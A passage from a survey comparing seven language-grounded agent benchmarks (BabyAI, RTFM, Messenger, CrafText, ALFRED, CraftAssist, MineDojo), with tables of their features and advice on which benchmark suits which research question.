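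The yes-or-no format also leaves out how a feature works. RTFM and Messenger have identical rows, although only Messenger makes the agent learn which symbol each name refers to. RTFM, Messenger and MineDojo all have a tick for generated worlds, but RTFM generates the rules while MineDojo generates the landscape.

The table's biggest omission is that it has no column for whether the rules change between games. Changing rules are the main feature of RTFM and Messenger, yet each has three ticks, the same as Touchdown, ALFRED and Cereal Bar.

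Counting ticks therefore doesn't rank the benchmarks. CraftAssist has six, more than every benchmark except MineDojo and CrafText, yet it doesn't have a score. The choice of columns also favours the benchmark of whoever chooses them. If the columns instead covered whether the rules change, whether people wrote the text, whether a wrong choice ends the game and whether the paper reports a human score, Messenger would have four ticks and CrafText none. That table would be equally accurate, but it wouldn't show which benchmark is better either.

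Only CrafText has a tick in the GPU column. Like SILG's frame rates, this column is about speed. In one test, CrafText ran about 9,100 steps per second across 1,024 parallel worlds, while the underlying game without instructions ran about 44,630. CrafText's speed is an advantage for training, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark tests language well.

### The seven benchmarks without ticks

The table below gives numbers and short descriptions instead of ticks. "Not stated" means the benchmark's own paper doesn't give the information. The first part covers the four grid worlds.

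| | BabyAI | RTFM | Messenger | CrafText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules | Fixed | New in every episode | Entities change roles between games | Fixed |
| Dynamic world | No, only the agent moves things | Monsters move, except in the easier variants | Entities chase or flee, except in stage 1 | Creatures move |
| Chance during play | None described | Monsters move at random 40% of the time | Not stated | Yes, but the affected actions are not stated |
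| What a program generates | Rooms, object positions, instructions | Rules, manuals, boards | Starting positions; the 108 games are fixed | Maps; the 3,924 instructions are fixed |
| Vocabulary | 31 words | 262 words (SILG's count) | 1,125 words (595 in SILG) | 2,923 or 3,423 words |
| Source of the text | A grammar | 32 templates that people wrote | Crowd workers | GPT-4 |
| Objects | 4 types in 6 colours | At least 13 monsters and 9 weapons | 12 entities | Total not stated |
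| Actions | 7 | 5 | 5 | 43 |
| Success checker | Program that checks the instruction | Win or loss in the game | Win or loss in the game | One program per type of task |
| Held-out splits | None by wording or combination | New combinations of rules | New roles and new sentences | New wordings; new combinations of objects |

The other three have three-dimensional worlds.

| | ALFRED | CraftAssist | MineDojo |
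|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rules | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Dynamic world | None described | Animals and other players | Animals and monsters |
| Chance during play | None, demonstrations replay exactly | Not stated | Yes, according to CrafText's table |
| What a program generates | Object positions in 120 fixed rooms | Minecraft's landscape | Minecraft's landscape and about half the goals |
| Vocabulary | Not stated | Not stated | Over 3,000 words, according to CrafText's table |
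| Source of the text | Crowd workers | Templates for 800,000 commands, people for 28,623 | Templates, the researchers, YouTube and GPT-3 |
| Objects | 58 types, plus 26 types of receptacle | A few hundred types of block, plus animals | Hundreds of items, plus animals and monsters |
| Actions | 13, of which 7 act on objects | Scripted routines such as move, build and dig | 7 that act on objects, plus movement |
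| Success checker | Program that checks the room at the end | None | Program for 1,581 tasks, MineCLIP for 1,560 |
| Held-out splits | New rooms | Not stated | No separate tests of wording and goals, according to CrafText's authors |

CraftAssist sets no objective or reward, so it is a platform on which someone could build a benchmark. Researchers can score its parser against the structured commands in the dataset, but this measures how well the parser translates sentences into commands, not whether it links words to anything in the world.

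### Which benchmark for which question

BabyAI is useful for measuring how much practice an agent needs to learn a piece of language, because each level isolates a few skills. For example, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues found that an agent needed 204,000 to 241,000 demonstrations to learn to pick up objects described by their location, but only 71,000 to 89,000 if it had already learned to go to a named object. Earlier practice didn't always help. Agents that first trained in a maze with a single object needed 444,000 to 602,000 demonstrations to learn to follow "go to" instructions in a maze full of objects, compared with 341,000 to 409,000 without that training. BabyAI is less useful for testing large language models, which already know its words and succeed at most of its tasks.

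RTFM is suited to testing whether an agent can combine several facts from a text. A score well above 50% is good evidence that the agent used both the goal and the manual, but not that it knows what a word like "goblin" means.

Messenger tests the link between names and things. Its simple rules also make it easy to alter the text in a controlled way. Hanjie and colleagues replaced a description such as "the mage is an enemy" with "the mage is not the message" in a quarter of episodes, so that the agent had to work out the mage's role from the other two sentences. EMMA, trained with such sentences, won 59% of second-stage test games, compared with 85% in the ordinary version. The standard deviation over three runs was 33 points, so EMMA probably learned to handle negation in some runs but not in others. In another test, an extra sentence about an entity that wasn't in the game lowered the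 win rate only to 78%.

Messenger's third stage is also the best choice for testing words about movement, such as "fleeing".

ALFRED suits questions about ordinary human requests and about robots that must find objects in an image. Its overall success rate can be too low to show anything about language, as it was for the first agents. Their results by task type are more informative. In familiar rooms, the best agent of Shridhar and colleagues succeeded in 9.6% of tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp and 0.9% of those that involved stacking objects. In new rooms, it failed at every type of task. Scores on single sub-goals are even better for finding where an agent goes wrong.

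CrafText has the most suitable design for measuring sensitivity to wording, because each goal has several phrasings that share one checker. Comparing phrasings works best on goals the agent can already achieve when the wording is plain.

CraftAssist is best suited to studying what people ask a helper to do and how a bot can resolve an unclear request by asking a question. Its data could also support work on the names for parts of buildings. Gray and colleagues recorded every step as people built 2,586 houses, and crowd workers labelled parts such as walls and roofs in 2,050 of them, using 1,038 different labels.

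MineDojo covers the widest range of tasks, so it suits testing how much an agent can do in one game from short requests. Its tasks scored by code give stronger evidence than its creative tasks.

None of the seven benchmarks is a good test of whether a language model will follow written rules that contradict what it has learned about Minecraft. RTFM's rules do change, but a model's training gives it no strong prior about whether fanatical swords beat fire goblins. Mars, the version of Crafter with altered recipes, is a better test.
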